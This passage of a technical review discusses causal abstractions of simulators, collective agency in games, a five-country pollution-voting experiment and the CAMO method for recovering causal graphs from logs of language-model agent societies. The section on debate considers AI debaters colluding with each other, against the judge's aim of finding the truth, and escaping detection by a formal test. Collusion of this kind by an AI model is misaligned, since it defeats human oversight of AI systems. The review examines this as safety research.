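When the new runs included lockdowns, training on lockdowns reduced the network's error by a factor of 14 and the hybrid's by a factor of more than 5. Without that training, the network had the largest error of all on these runs. It had predicted runs without lockdowns very well, so checking it only on familiar kinds of run would not have revealed the problem.

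Training on lockdowns also raised the errors of the network and the hybrid by about 40% on runs without lockdowns. The paper calls this drop in performance minor, but the error of the equations more than quadrupled. The equations can adapt only through the translated probabilities, and a translation that works for lockdowns probably works less well for everything else.

The errors were large enough to change policy advice. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than none. The recurrent network trained without lockdowns ranked "no lockdown" as the best policy in one of five repeats and never ranked it as the worst. None of the surrogates trained with lockdowns ranked "no lockdown" best, though the equations failed to rank it worst in two of five repeats. In one example, the hybrid trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections.

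In those training runs, the chance of infection differed from run to run but never changed during a run. Similarly, an archive of agent traces may cover hundreds of different instructions for a reviewer but contain no run in which somebody changed the instructions halfway through. A model fitted to such an archive could predict the effects of new instructions well but the effects of a mid-run change badly.

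The published 2024 version of *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, by Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, adds a test on a simulated ecosystem of grass, sheep and wolves. The intervention introduces bears, which eat both sheep and wolves, at a chosen time. Training on runs with bears again improved every surrogate's predictions of the bears' effects. But even after this training, predator-prey equations used alone had about 25 times the error of the recurrent network, so data on the right interventions did not make up for an unsuitable kind of model.

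Because the loss is an average, a surrogate can have a low loss and still be badly wrong about a particular intervention. Dyer and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. If $C$ is the average negative log-probability that the surrogate gives to the simulator's outcomes, then a randomly drawn intervention has a divergence of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $C/\varepsilon$. But $C$ includes the simulator's own randomness. For the best epidemic surrogate it was about 1,990, so the bound is uninformative for any smaller divergence. The errors on new runs are much better evidence that the method works.

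The surrogates ran only about three times as fast as the simulators in these small examples. Dyer and colleagues leave open how many simulated runs the method needs in general. They also assume that someone has already chosen the value mapping. That is reasonable for an epidemic, where officials know they want to count infections, but less so for the "morale" of a group of language model agents.

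In *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2024) present a related method that learns more of the summary. It learns a small causal model that explains one chosen outcome of a simulator. They prove that this model is identifiable for continuous variables under shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable instead of fixing its value. Dyer and colleagues point out that the method assumes linear relationships and Gaussian noise, and that it explains the outcome at one fixed time, so it would not describe the course of an epidemic.

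### Groups as agents

The epidemic surrogate predicts what a population will do but doesn't represent it as having a goal. People often attribute goals to groups, as when they say that a company wants to enter a market. Jørgensen and colleagues ask when this is justified. They propose a behavioural criterion, under which a group is a collective agent if treating it as one agent with one goal correctly predicts how it responds to interventions. Its members don't need to share a plan or be aware of the group. Their motivation is safety, since several simple AI systems might together pursue a goal that none of them has alone.

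We can infer agents' goals from how their behaviour changes when circumstances change, so the causal model has to represent such changes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) does this by pairing each ordinary variable, such as an agent's vote, with a mechanism variable that stores the rule for producing it. For a decision, the rule is the agent's policy, which specifies what the agent does in each situation it might observe. One mechanism variable can depend on others, since a rational player may switch policy if the payoffs change or another player adopts a new policy. These dependencies may form loops because each player's best policy can depend on the other's, and a solution is a set of mutually consistent policies. When every player makes one decision and responds as well as possible to the others, the solutions are the Nash equilibria, in which no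 player can gain by changing policy alone.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent in these terms. Let $\tilde{S}$ be the mechanism variable for a decision, and let $\tilde{c}$ be a setting of all the other mechanism variables. The decision-maker responds rationally to a utility function $U$ if, for every $\tilde{c}$, it adopts a policy

$$\tilde{s} \in \arg\max_{\tilde{s}'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s}',\,\tilde{c}}\,[U].$$

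The condition must hold for every $\tilde{c}$, so a policy that maximises $U$ under the present circumstances must also change in the right way if someone alters the payoffs, the environment or the other agents. Other standards of rationality, such as getting within a small margin of the best result, can replace exact maximisation.

### Why anything can count as an agent

If $U$ is 5 whatever happens, every policy maximises it. A coordinator that accepts every proposal is then a perfectly rational agent with this utility, and so is one that rejects every proposal or tosses a coin. Describing a coordinator this way makes no false predictions because it doesn't predict what the coordinator will do.

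The constant utility is an extreme case of a problem long known in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. Behaviour generally does not identify a single utility function. Multiplying a utility by a positive number, for example, never changes which policy is best, so no amount of data on choices can distinguish an agent that values each fixed bug at 1 from one that values it at 10, if neither values anything else.

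Jørgensen and colleagues respond by defining a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour, given its inputs, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanism variables. A coordinator that always applies the same rule to the votes does not qualify, even if the rule is sensible.

This condition excludes fixed rules but not constant utilities. A coordinator could switch between accepting everything and rejecting everything each time somebody edits another agent's instructions. Its behaviour would change with the other mechanisms and it would still maximise a constant utility, so it would meet the definition of a non-trivial agent. To say something about the coordinator's goal, an analyst also has to require a utility that would have ruled out some of the policies the coordinator could have adopted.

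### Collective agents

A mechanized abstraction applies the consistency condition to models with mechanism variables. As in constructive abstraction, each high-level variable summarises its own cluster of low-level variables, but the intervention mapping translates changes in low-level mechanisms into changes in high-level ones. If a game has several equilibria, both levels must give the same set of outcome distributions. The abstraction is strong if every setting of the high-level mechanisms can be produced by some low-level intervention. A group counts as a collective agent if a high-level model of this kind represents it as one decision-maker that responds rationally to some utility.

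A shared goal does not guarantee that a group is a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents with the same utility. We can picture them as two programmers who each choose an old or a new version of a library. Each gets 1 if both choose the old version, 2 if both choose the new one, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing the old version is an equilibrium, because neither programmer gains by switching alone, but a single agent in control of both choices would always pick the new version. The low level (two programmers) has two possible outcomes and the high level (one agent) has only one, so the abstraction fails. It succeeds if each programmer assumes when choosing that the other will adapt. Whether the pair is a collective agent therefore depends on how the members reason about each other as well as on what they want.

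Conversely, a system can pursue a goal that none of its parts has. In an actor-critic algorithm, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic minimises its error in predicting the reward for each possible action, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither maximises the reward itself. Taken separately, neither seems to have an incentive to influence the state of the environment, though the system as a whole clearly does.

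A critic that minimises its error predicts the true expected reward of each action, so the actor chooses the action with the highest true expected reward. If the rewards or the environment change, the critic's predictions change too, and the actor follows them. A high-level model can therefore leave out the critic and describe a single agent that maximises reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a strong mechanized abstraction. However, it has no counterpart for interventions on the critic, so it cannot predict what the system will do if an engineer fixes the critic's predictions at false values.

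Another of their results gives conditions under which a high-level variable in a strong mechanized abstraction cannot be a non-trivial agent. It assumes that the value mapping loses no information about the variable's direct causes, and that the low-level mechanisms behind the variable are independent, meaning that each mechanism's rule stays the same whatever happens to the others. The proof is that if every component follows a fixed rule and the mapping preserves all the inputs, the same inputs always lead to the same distribution of behaviour, so nothing at the high level can adapt.

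The biased coordinator from the earlier vote shows why the assumption about inputs matters. Its rule is fixed, but an analyst who records only the number of yes votes will find that its acceptance rate for a lone yes depends on how often that vote comes from agent 1. New instructions that make agent 1 vote differently would therefore seem to change the coordinator's policy, when the apparent change comes entirely from reducing the votes to a count.

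Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026), in *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures*, prove that if one variable causally depends on another in the high-level model, there is a corresponding causal dependency in the low-level model of the individual agents. An analyst can therefore establish that an influence exists in the low-level model by reasoning about the smaller, high-level model, provided that the high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one.

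### Five countries vote on pollution

To measure how closely a group resembles a single agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The smallest country has 99 citizens and the largest 412. Each country votes on its own level of pollution, $q_c$, and the levels add up to a world total, $Q$. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility

$$u_{ci} = a_{ci}\, q_c - b_{ci}\, q_c^2 - d_{ci}\, Q^2.$$

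Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and are harmed by the world's total pollution. The researchers intervene by lowering the citizens' values of $a_{ci}$, as a tax or a campaign might, and then compute the new equilibrium.

The high-level model has five agents instead of 1,000. It gives each country a utility of the same form, $A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2$. A country that takes the other countries' pollution as given does best where the derivative of this utility is zero, which gives

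$$q_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{2} - \delta_c\, Q, \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{A_c}{B_c}, \quad \delta_c = \frac{D_c}{B_c}.$$

Only the two ratios appear, because multiplying a country's whole utility by a positive constant doesn't change its choices. A single equilibrium doesn't identify even these ratios, since it gives one equation per country for two unknowns. Suppose a country pollutes 1.5 when the total is 8. It may gain little from pollution and not care about the total ($\alpha = 3$, $\delta = 0$), or it may gain a lot but restrain itself for the sake of the total ($\alpha = 9$, $\delta = 0.375$). Both explanations fit equally well, but they lead to different predictions. If cuts elsewhere brought the total down to 6, the country would still pollute 1.5 under the first explanation but would increase its pollution to 2.25 under the second.

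To separate the two ratios, Jørgensen and colleagues assume that the interventions change $\alpha_c$ but not $\delta_c$. For each country, they run ten interventions that affect only the citizens of other countries. The country's own $\alpha_c$ stays constant while the total $Q$ varies, so the slope of a regression of $q_c$ on $Q$ gives $-\delta_c$. They then train a neural network as the intervention mapping. It takes the changes to all 1,000 citizens' preferences and returns five values of $\alpha_c$, which the equilibrium formula converts into predicted pollution levels. They train it on 1,000 interventions, minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual levels, and test it on 500 new ones.

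They repeat this for three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make truthful reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under the random dictator rule, a lottery picks one citizen from each country, and the chosen citizens' utilities determine the result. The baseline always predicts the equilibrium that occurs without intervention. The table gives mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

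| | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error of the high-level model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Change in error | −95.0% | −88.6% | +9.3% |

For the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the abstraction is exact in theory, because a sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility and the interventions leave $\delta_c$ unchanged. The regression also recovered $\delta_c$ perfectly, so the remaining error of 0.062 comes from the neural network. This shows how much error can come from estimation even when the abstraction is exact. For median voting, the abstraction is not guaranteed to be exact, because the median voter may change as the total changes. The error of 0.142 must therefore combine the network's error with any error from the abstraction itself, and the experiment does not separate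 them.

The two low errors are weaker evidence of collective agency than they look. For any estimates of $\delta_c$ and any pollution levels, setting $\alpha_c = 2(q_c + \delta_c Q)$ makes the equilibrium formula return exactly those levels. Because the network can set $\alpha_c$ freely, the formula excludes no outcome. An ordinary neural network that predicted pollution directly from the interventions might have been just as accurate without treating the countries as agents, but Jørgensen and colleagues do not report that comparison.

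A stricter test would let each country's $\alpha_c$ depend only on the preferences of its own citizens. The model would then have to predict how a country reacts when only foreigners' preferences change, using only that country's $\delta_c$ and the new behaviour of the other countries. This prediction about rational response could fail. The regressions that estimate $\delta_c$ come close to this test, since they hold a country's own citizens fixed.

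### What the random dictator result means

The failure under the random dictator rule could mean that the countries are not agents in the required sense, or that the method failed to find the right model. Jørgensen and colleagues point to an estimation problem. If the lottery picks a citizen who gains a lot from pollution, the country pollutes more and the world total rises. For example, the country's pollution might go from 1.5 to 2.5 and the total only from 8 to 8.4, because the other countries cut back a little. In a regression, this would look like evidence that the country pollutes more because the total is higher, when the influence runs the other way.

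To avoid this bias, they skipped the regression for this rule and set $\delta_c$ to the average of $d_{ci}/b_{ci}$ over each country's citizens. They could do this only because they had written the citizens' utilities themselves. They also mention that one could instead run several regressions, each with a fixed dictator, and average the slopes.

A poor value of $\delta_c$ does not fully explain the failure. The network could have compensated by adjusting $\alpha_c$, since the formula can produce any pollution levels whatever $\delta_c$ is. It could therefore have matched the baseline by returning the same five numbers for every intervention, so doing 9.3% worse is a failure of estimation. The likely cause is overfitting, because the network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 training examples, and the lottery seems to affect the outcome much more than the interventions do. The baseline's error was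 4.6 under this rule, compared with about 1.25 under the others.

Most of the 4.6 average error would probably remain even with perfect estimation, because the lottery's result can't be predicted. But the consistency condition requires only the right distribution of outcomes, which an average error on single outcomes does not measure. Even without an experiment, the voting rule implies that a model in which each country has fixed preferences cannot be exact here, because it predicts one outcome where the simulator produces many.

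A different high-level model, which draws each country's $\alpha_c$ and $\delta_c$ from those of its citizens, would reproduce the whole distribution of results, because each country behaves exactly like an agent with its dictator's utility once the lottery has picked the dictators. This model is an abstraction, but it would need nearly all the detail of the 1,000 citizens. It is an open question whether a much smaller abstraction would come close enough. Researchers could test this by repeating each intervention with many lotteries and comparing the distribution of results with the predictions of models of increasing size.

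Language model agents create the same difficulty, because they sample their words. If an analyst regresses one team's confidence on the average confidence of all teams on a platform, a chance rise in that team's confidence raises both numbers. Randomly changing the other teams' instructions would help, as in the pollution experiment, provided the analyst uses only the variation that those changes cause.

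### From voters to language model agents

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the framework to debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Debate depends on the two sides being real opponents. If they colluded, they would amount to a collective agent with some aim other than helping the judge find the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the result about independent mechanisms might help rule out collusion. They also propose looking for goals that emerge in larger networks of agents that communicate through messages, shared memory or a common environment.

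The theorem would offer only limited reassurance about debate. Debaters whose weights and standing instructions stay the same already satisfy the assumption of independent mechanisms. If the high-level model also keeps everything they read, the theorem implies that the pair is not a non-trivial agent. But such debaters can still adapt to what they read, including hints about what the judge rewards or signals from the opponent. The definition treats this adaptation as a fixed rule applied to new inputs, so a pair could collude in every debate and still not qualify as a collective agent.

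The framework also describes equilibria but not how agents reach them. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that agents that learn at the same time keep changing one another's circumstances, and that some learning algorithms cycle without settling. They suggest studying large systems through a simplified game in which each move is the choice of a whole trained policy. A discussion between language model agents may also end at a message limit, long before it reaches anything like an equilibrium.

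They don't attempt to estimate a collective agent from logs, and the pollution experiment suggests why this would be hard. It relied on interventions on particular citizens, and the researchers could compute the equilibrium after each one. A log of a group that always works under the same instructions is more like many noisy observations of a single equilibrium. Averaging the runs reduces the noise but still leaves one equation with two unknowns. Using the noise to separate the unknowns brings back the bias that appeared with the random dictator.

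## Recovering causal graphs from the logs of simulated LLM societies

In the pollution experiment, the researchers wrote the citizens' utilities themselves and chose the high-level variables in advance. In *CAMO*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) start with only a simulation of language model agents, its logs, and one group outcome, such as how polarised the agents' opinions become. Their method, also called CAMO, tries to recover the causes of that outcome automatically.

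Few studies other than CAMO try to recover causal graphs from the logs of simulated LLM societies. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) surveys work on failure attribution, which also builds causal graphs from execution logs, but mainly to find what made a run fail. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes shares of a group outcome to individual agents and steps. It expressly makes no claim about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, whereas CAMO makes claims about interventions.

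### The smallest sufficient set of variables

CAMO searches for the Markov boundary of the outcome rather than the whole causal graph of a simulation. The Markov boundary is the smallest set of variables that makes all the others redundant for predicting the outcome. In a complete causal graph, it consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. If nothing in the log comes after the outcome, the boundary contains only the direct causes.

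In the earlier example of two agents who read the same briefing, suppose the outcome is agent 2's vote. If the log includes the briefing, the outcome's Markov boundary contains only the briefing, because agent 1's vote doesn't help predict agent 2's once we know the briefing. If the log omits the briefing, the boundary includes agent 1's vote, even though overwriting that vote wouldn't change agent 2's. So a Markov boundary is a list of causes only if the log contains the common causes.

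CAMO adds the paths that lead from basic behaviours and settings to the boundary. On a delivery platform, for example, peak hours might increase demand, which overloads the riders. These paths come from a graph of hypotheses that language models extract from text and that CAMO then corrects using logs and interventions.

The recovered graph falls short of a causal abstraction in two ways. It has no functions, so it shows that one variable affects another but not by how much, and we cannot compute its abstraction error. Setting its group-level variables can also be ambiguous. For example, we can raise the ratio of orders to riders by adding orders or removing riders.

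### Proposing, testing and pruning factors

Five language model agents, separate from those in the simulation, do the analysis. One searches the literature on the kind of system being simulated and extracts hypotheses about which variables matter and what affects what. Another merges duplicates and gives each variable a formula that a program can compute from the logs, such as a ratio, a rolling average or a measure of network structure. If the sources disagree, it keeps the competing hypotheses.

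A third agent tests these candidate factors on the data. If $V$ is the current set of factors and $Y$ the outcome, it adds a factor $Z$ when

$$\hat H(Y \mid V) - \hat H(Y \mid V, Z) > \tau,$$

where $\hat H$ estimates the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. According to the appendix, CAMO estimates it by training a predictor and measuring its error on held-out records, concentrating on those that the current factors explain worst. The default threshold $\tau$ is zero, so any improvement is enough. The agent then removes factors that have become redundant and sends its reasons back, so that the second agent can propose better ones.

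Each run supplies one observation, a row of summary variables. This is the right unit for the statistics, but summarising a run discards the order of events. An alternative is to analyse the steps separately. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) does this for simulated physical environments, not language model societies, using the PC algorithm and PCMCI, a related algorithm for time series. Larger samples made the recovered graphs more stable, and stronger interventions brought them closer to the true ones.

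CAMO next runs a standard causal discovery algorithm on the surviving factors. Several graphs can fit the same observations, so the directions of some arrows may remain undetermined. The last two agents choose the most important of these arrows and design interventions to determine their directions. They start two runs from the same saved state with the same random seeds for the environment and the schedule, and change only one variable, $X$. If this consistently changes another variable, $Z$, CAMO treats the arrow from $X$ to $Z$ as confirmed. If the results contradict the hypotheses, it revises them and repeats the whole process.

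Pairing runs can greatly reduce the number needed. If outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$ and the two runs in a pair have correlation $\rho$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.8, reaching a given margin of error takes a fifth as many runs as it would without pairing. But the correlation may be much weaker in simulations with language model agents, because one different message changes every context that includes it.

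Yu and colleagues' proof rules out only graphs in which $X$ is not a cause of $Z$ at all, so the effect of $X$ on $Z$ could still be indirect. For example, peak hours may delay deliveries only by raising demand. An experimenter would have to hold demand fixed to find out whether there is also a direct arrow from peak hours to delays.

### A delivery platform with a known graph

To test CAMO, Yu and colleagues built a simulated food delivery platform with 12 merchants, 41 customers and 20 riders. Language models make decisions for the agents, such as whether a rider accepts an order. The researchers designed the causal graph themselves and calibrated the simulator with statistics from the Chinese delivery company Meituan.

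The outcome measures disorder in delivery times. Let $H_T$ be the entropy of the gap between actual and promised delivery times, which is higher when the gaps are more varied, and let $H_{\text{best}} \approx 1.16$ be its value when the platform works best. Then

$$Y = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{H_T - H_{\text{best}}}{H_{\text{best}}}\right).$$

Yu and colleagues interpret values near 1 as large-scale delay or collapse, but entropy measures how much lateness varies across orders rather than how late they are. If every order were exactly an hour late, $H_T$ would be zero and $Y$ would be negative, a better score than the platform's best performance.

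They compare CAMO with four standard algorithms. PC starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes the connection between any two that are independent when some other variables are held fixed. It then works out the directions of the remaining connections where it can. FCI extends PC to allow for hidden common causes. GES adds and then removes arrows to improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. MMHC uses independence tests to shortlist connections and a score to choose among them.

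The table shows the results for the graph of logged variables. F1 combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and is 1 for a perfect graph. Errors are extra, missing, reversed or undirected connections. The other methods that use a language model all used DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Method | F1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.26 | 23 |
| FCI | 0.17 | 29 |
| GES | 0.14 | 20 |
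| MMHC | 0.13 | 20 |
| Best method using only a language model's reasoning | 0.74 | 7 |
| Best hybrid of statistics and a language model | 0.85 | 3 |
| CAMO with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.96 | 1 |
| CAMO with GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 2 |
| CAMO with Qwen3-235B | 0.86 | 4 |
| CAMO with Gemma3-27B | 0.80 | 6 |
| CAMO with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.74 | 9 |

The standard algorithms did about as well as chance. The true graph has 13 arrows among nine logged variables, so an arrow drawn at random would have an 18% chance of being correct. The reported scores imply that PC proposed 25 arrows, of which five, or 20%, were correct. It found ten of the 13 true connections but reversed half of them.

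Too little data could explain this. Yu and colleagues sort values into five levels, so testing whether two variables are independent given two others spreads the runs over $5^4 = 625$ combinations. Even a few thousand runs would leave only a handful in each. They don't state how many runs they used, even in the appendix, and the code repository for *CAMO* lists the method's programs but neither the simulator nor any logs.

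The comparison may also understate what the standard algorithms can do. The software settings show that the method labelled GES was an ordinary hill-climbing search. Hill climbing changes one graph step by step, whereas GES itself searches over sets of equivalent graphs. None of the four algorithms received the order of events, which would have ruled out some of the reversed arrows.

CAMO makes only two fewer errors than the best hybrid, on a single graph. The error counts are whole numbers, apparently from one trial per method, so we can't tell how much they would vary across runs of the language models.

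### What comes from traces and what from prior knowledge

The best method that used only a language model's reasoning scored 0.74 without running any statistical tests, far above the algorithms that used only data. This is possible because a person could guess several of the graph's arrows from everyday experience of ordering food at busy times. CAMO's literature search might also have found earlier papers in which the same research group introduced the outcome measure.

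Yu and colleagues also tested CAMO with GPT-5 mini, removing one part at a time. This time they scored the full graph, which has 20 arrows and includes constructed factors as well as logged variables.

| Version of CAMO | Boundary F1 | Errors in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.80 | 5 |
| Without hypotheses from text | 0.00 | 23 |
| Without restoring missed factors | 0.67 | 9 |
| Without interventions | 0.80 | 10 |
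| Without competing hypotheses | 0.67 | 6 |

The boundary has only two members, so its score changes in large steps. A method that finds both and adds one false member gets 0.80.

Without the text, CAMO found neither of the two boundary members, and its graph contained only the logged variables. Both members are apparently constructed factors, which CAMO could not select once the agents that construct them were gone. Removing those agents took away both the group-level variables and the hypotheses about arrows, so the result doesn't show that data are useless for finding causes. An experiment that kept the formulas for the group-level variables but withheld the hypotheses would show how much each contributes.

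Removing the interventions doubled the errors from 5 to 10. Both versions found all 20 true arrows and left none undirected, so the interventions removed five false arrows without adding or orienting any true ones. Yu and colleagues describe the interventions' main role as filtering out redundant structure. The correct directions must have come from the text and the logs, and the failure of PC suggests that most came from the text.

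The logs did help to select factors. When a language model proposed factors from a description of the simulation alone, it found neither member of the boundary and included six variables that don't affect the outcome. With a sample of the data, it found one member but still included six irrelevant variables. The complete CAMO, using the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, found both members and included no irrelevant variables. Several rounds of revision without feedback from data found neither member, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference.

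The benchmark shows that CAMO can use logs to choose among sensible hypotheses, but not that it could discover a surprising mechanism. Researchers could test for the latter by giving the variables neutral names, or by building a simulator that defies common sense, for example one in which tired riders accept more orders. A method that learned mainly from logs would score about as well as before.

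There is a further doubt about the known graph itself. It contains the mechanisms that the researchers built in, but a language model playing a rider may react to anything in its prompt. If it refuses more orders in the evening because it "feels" tired, an arrow from time of day to refusals would count as an error even though it is real. Yu and colleagues state that CAMO never sees the true graph. (One of its prompts has an input labelled "gt_feedback", under the heading "Data Feedback", which they don't define.)

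The system in *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) writes a simulator's known mechanisms directly into a graph instead of inferring them from the simulator's output. Doing the same for the delivery platform would leave only the mechanisms behind the language models' decisions to discover.

### Tests without a known graph

Yu and colleagues also tried CAMO on two existing simulations. In Smallville, a small town of language model agents, the outcome was coordination, such as agents turning up to a Valentine's Day party. In AgentSociety, a larger simulation, they studied polarisation and the spread of inflammatory messages. Nobody knows the true graphs, so they tested whether CAMO's graphs ranked effective interventions above ineffective ones.

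For each outcome, they fixed a list of 12 interventions in advance. Each changed one setting, such as how many agents heard about the party or how strictly the platform moderated posts. They included many placebos, such as very small changes. They then ran each intervention with several random seeds and labelled it effective if the outcome differed significantly from the outcome without intervention. They did not give these labels to any of the methods.

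A random walk turns a graph into a ranking of interventions. The walk starts at the outcome, follows the arrows backwards and sometimes jumps back to the start. The more often it visits an intervention's variable, the higher that intervention ranks. In every case, three of CAMO's top five interventions were effective, a precision of 0.60. The best alternatives reached 0.40 for coordination, 0.50 for polarisation and 0.26 for inflammatory messages.

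CAMO's precision of 0.60 is probably the maximum possible. Yu and colleagues don't report how many interventions were effective, but CAMO's other ranking scores are possible only if there were exactly three for each outcome. CAMO therefore ranked all three in its top five. A random ranking would have a precision of 0.25 on average.

Still, this test is narrow. An intervention counts as effective if it detectably changes the outcome in either direction, and more seeds would make smaller changes detectable. The ranking ignores the size of an intervention, so large and tiny changes to the same setting get the same score. An intervention also scores zero if its variable is missing from the graph, which penalises a method for choosing different variables. CAMO can also run its own interventions on the simulator while building its graph, whereas PC has only the logs.

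### What the convergence theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that CAMO's search for factors converges. Let $F_t$ be the information that the logs contain about the outcome beyond what the factors in round $t$ already capture. Suppose each round has at least probability $p$ of reducing $F_t$ by at least a fraction $C$, and never increases it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[F_t] \le (1 - pC)^t F_0.$$

If half the rounds succeed and each success removes half of what remains, about a tenth is left after eight rounds.

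The assumption already contains most of this conclusion, because it requires the language models to keep finding useful factors however little remains to explain. Suppose late deliveries depend partly on the tone of riders' messages, and none of CAMO's formulas can measure tone. Then $F_t$ cannot fall below some positive level, and the assumption fails. Yu and colleagues estimate $p$ and $C$ from completed searches, so the estimates describe past progress but cannot guarantee further progress.

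A step in another of their proofs needs an extra condition because it simultaneously removes every factor that is redundant given the others. For example, if the number of riders is fixed, the number who refuse orders and the percentage who refuse carry the same information. Each is redundant given the other, so the step would delete both. Removing one factor at a time avoids this, but which one remains depends on the order.

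Even if $F_t$ reached zero, the factors would only predict the outcome as well as the full logs do, and they could still include agent 1's vote in place of an unlogged briefing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that CAMO may miss confounders that are neither in the logs nor expressible as factors. They also limit their claims to the simulator they tested, since its causes may differ from those in a real delivery company or another simulator.

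### Writing the causal model first

*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) avoids searching for a causal graph by specifying one before the simulation runs. Given a scenario such as "two people bargaining over a mug", the system uses GPT-4 to write a structural causal model with an outcome and its possible causes. It then creates agents that differ in those causes, runs the simulation for every combination, measures the outcome from the agents' answers to questions and fits a linear model. Because the system sets the causes itself, no hidden common cause can produce their apparent effects.

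The system ran 405 conversations in the bargaining scenario, varying the buyer's budget, the seller's minimum price and the seller's attachment to the mug. Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the probability of a deal by 3.7 percentage points, and each extra dollar in the seller's minimum price lowered it by 3.5. In 80 simulated job interviews for a lawyer, passing the bar exam raised the probability of an offer by 75 percentage points, while the applicant's height had no detectable effect. The four scenarios, which also included a bail hearing and an auction, took about 1,070 runs over five hours and cost just over $1,000.

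Manning and colleagues then used their data to show what can go wrong without the experimental design. Both the buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price affected the conversation's length. An analyst who had only the logs might reasonably include whether a deal occurred as another cause of length. When Manning and colleagues added this variable, the estimated effects of the budget and the minimum price shrank towards zero and were no longer significant. Controlling for the deal biases the estimates because the deal is itself a result of the conversation.

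The experimenters also ran GES on the bail hearing data. GES correctly linked the defendant's previous convictions to the bail amount but couldn't determine the direction of causation. The experimenters knew the direction because they had set the number of convictions before the hearing began.

The auction shows that a high-level model can have all the right arrows and still make wrong predictions. Three bidders had private budgets, and the fitted model correctly included an effect of each budget on the final price, of about 30 cents per dollar. But the price in such an auction is close to the second-highest budget, so it should stay the same if the highest bidder's budget rises from $300 to $350. The linear model predicts an increase of about $15. It is roughly right on average because each bidder sets the price about a third of the time. Its mean squared error was 725, compared with 128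 for auction theory. A model with the second-highest budget as its variable explained 98% of the variation in price.

Manning and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the results of the experiments from their descriptions. It correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 10 of 12 cases, and whether the effect would be statistically significant in 10 of 12, but its estimates of effect size were on average 13 times too large. The delivery benchmark scores CAMO only on which arrows exist and where they point, so it tests what a language model is good at guessing and leaves out effect sizes.

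Specifying the model first has its own drawbacks. The system tests only the causes somebody thought of, and nobody had included the second-highest budget. It also varies only what the agents are told before they start, whereas a model of a group needs variables that arise during a run, such as early agreement. Randomising the budgets identifies their effects on both the deal and the length of the conversation, but not whether the deal affects the length or the length affects the deal.

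No independent test of CAMO appears to exist yet. In the closest later work, *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) also specify the causes first. They write a rule as a sentence, record a prediction about its effect on the group, add the sentence to every agent's profile and compare the result to a matched run without it. Across four simulated worlds, 12 of 23 rules had an effect in the predicted direction, judged by a 90% interval.

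Their results suggest caution about any cause that an experimenter changes through a prompt, including CAMO's confirmed arrows. In a game about contributing to a shared project, differently worded versions of a rule about disliking inequality moved cooperation in opposite directions. The 268 configurations they used combined four language models with different wordings. Resamples of 40 configurations matched the full sample's conclusions about the rules' effects only 80.4% of the time, compared with 94.2% for resamples of 268.

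Liu and colleagues use the traces to check whether a rule works in the way its name implies. In a simulated neighbourhood, they told families that getting to know new neighbours improved their opinion of them. The sentence had no clear effect on segregation, but this is weak evidence about whether contact reduces segregation, because families given the sentence directed only 34% of their actions towards neighbours, compared with 43% without it. In another world, some rules changed the group outcome, but they also changed contributions in the first period. Imitation could not have caused that early change, because the agents had not yet seen what anyone else contributed.

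## Measures of group-level structure computed from traces

Some researchers compute a statistic from the traces without using a causal graph. The statistic tests whether the state of the group predicts the group's future better than the states of single agents do. If it does, the group has some structure that nobody could find by studying its members one at a time, though that structure may not be causal.

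### Information that only the group carries

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, written $I(X;Y)$, is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the entropy of $Y$. It is zero if the two are independent.

Suppose two agents vote independently, each saying yes half the time, and a program sounds an alarm if they disagree (an exclusive-or rule). Neither vote alone gives any information about the alarm, which sounds half the time whichever way that agent votes. Together the votes determine the alarm, so they carry one bit about it. Information that sources provide jointly but not separately is called synergy. Now suppose agent 2 copies agent 1 and the alarm sounds whenever they vote no. Each vote alone then determines the alarm, so both provide the same bit. Information that each source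 provides on its own is called redundancy.

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, splits the information from two sources into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}.$$

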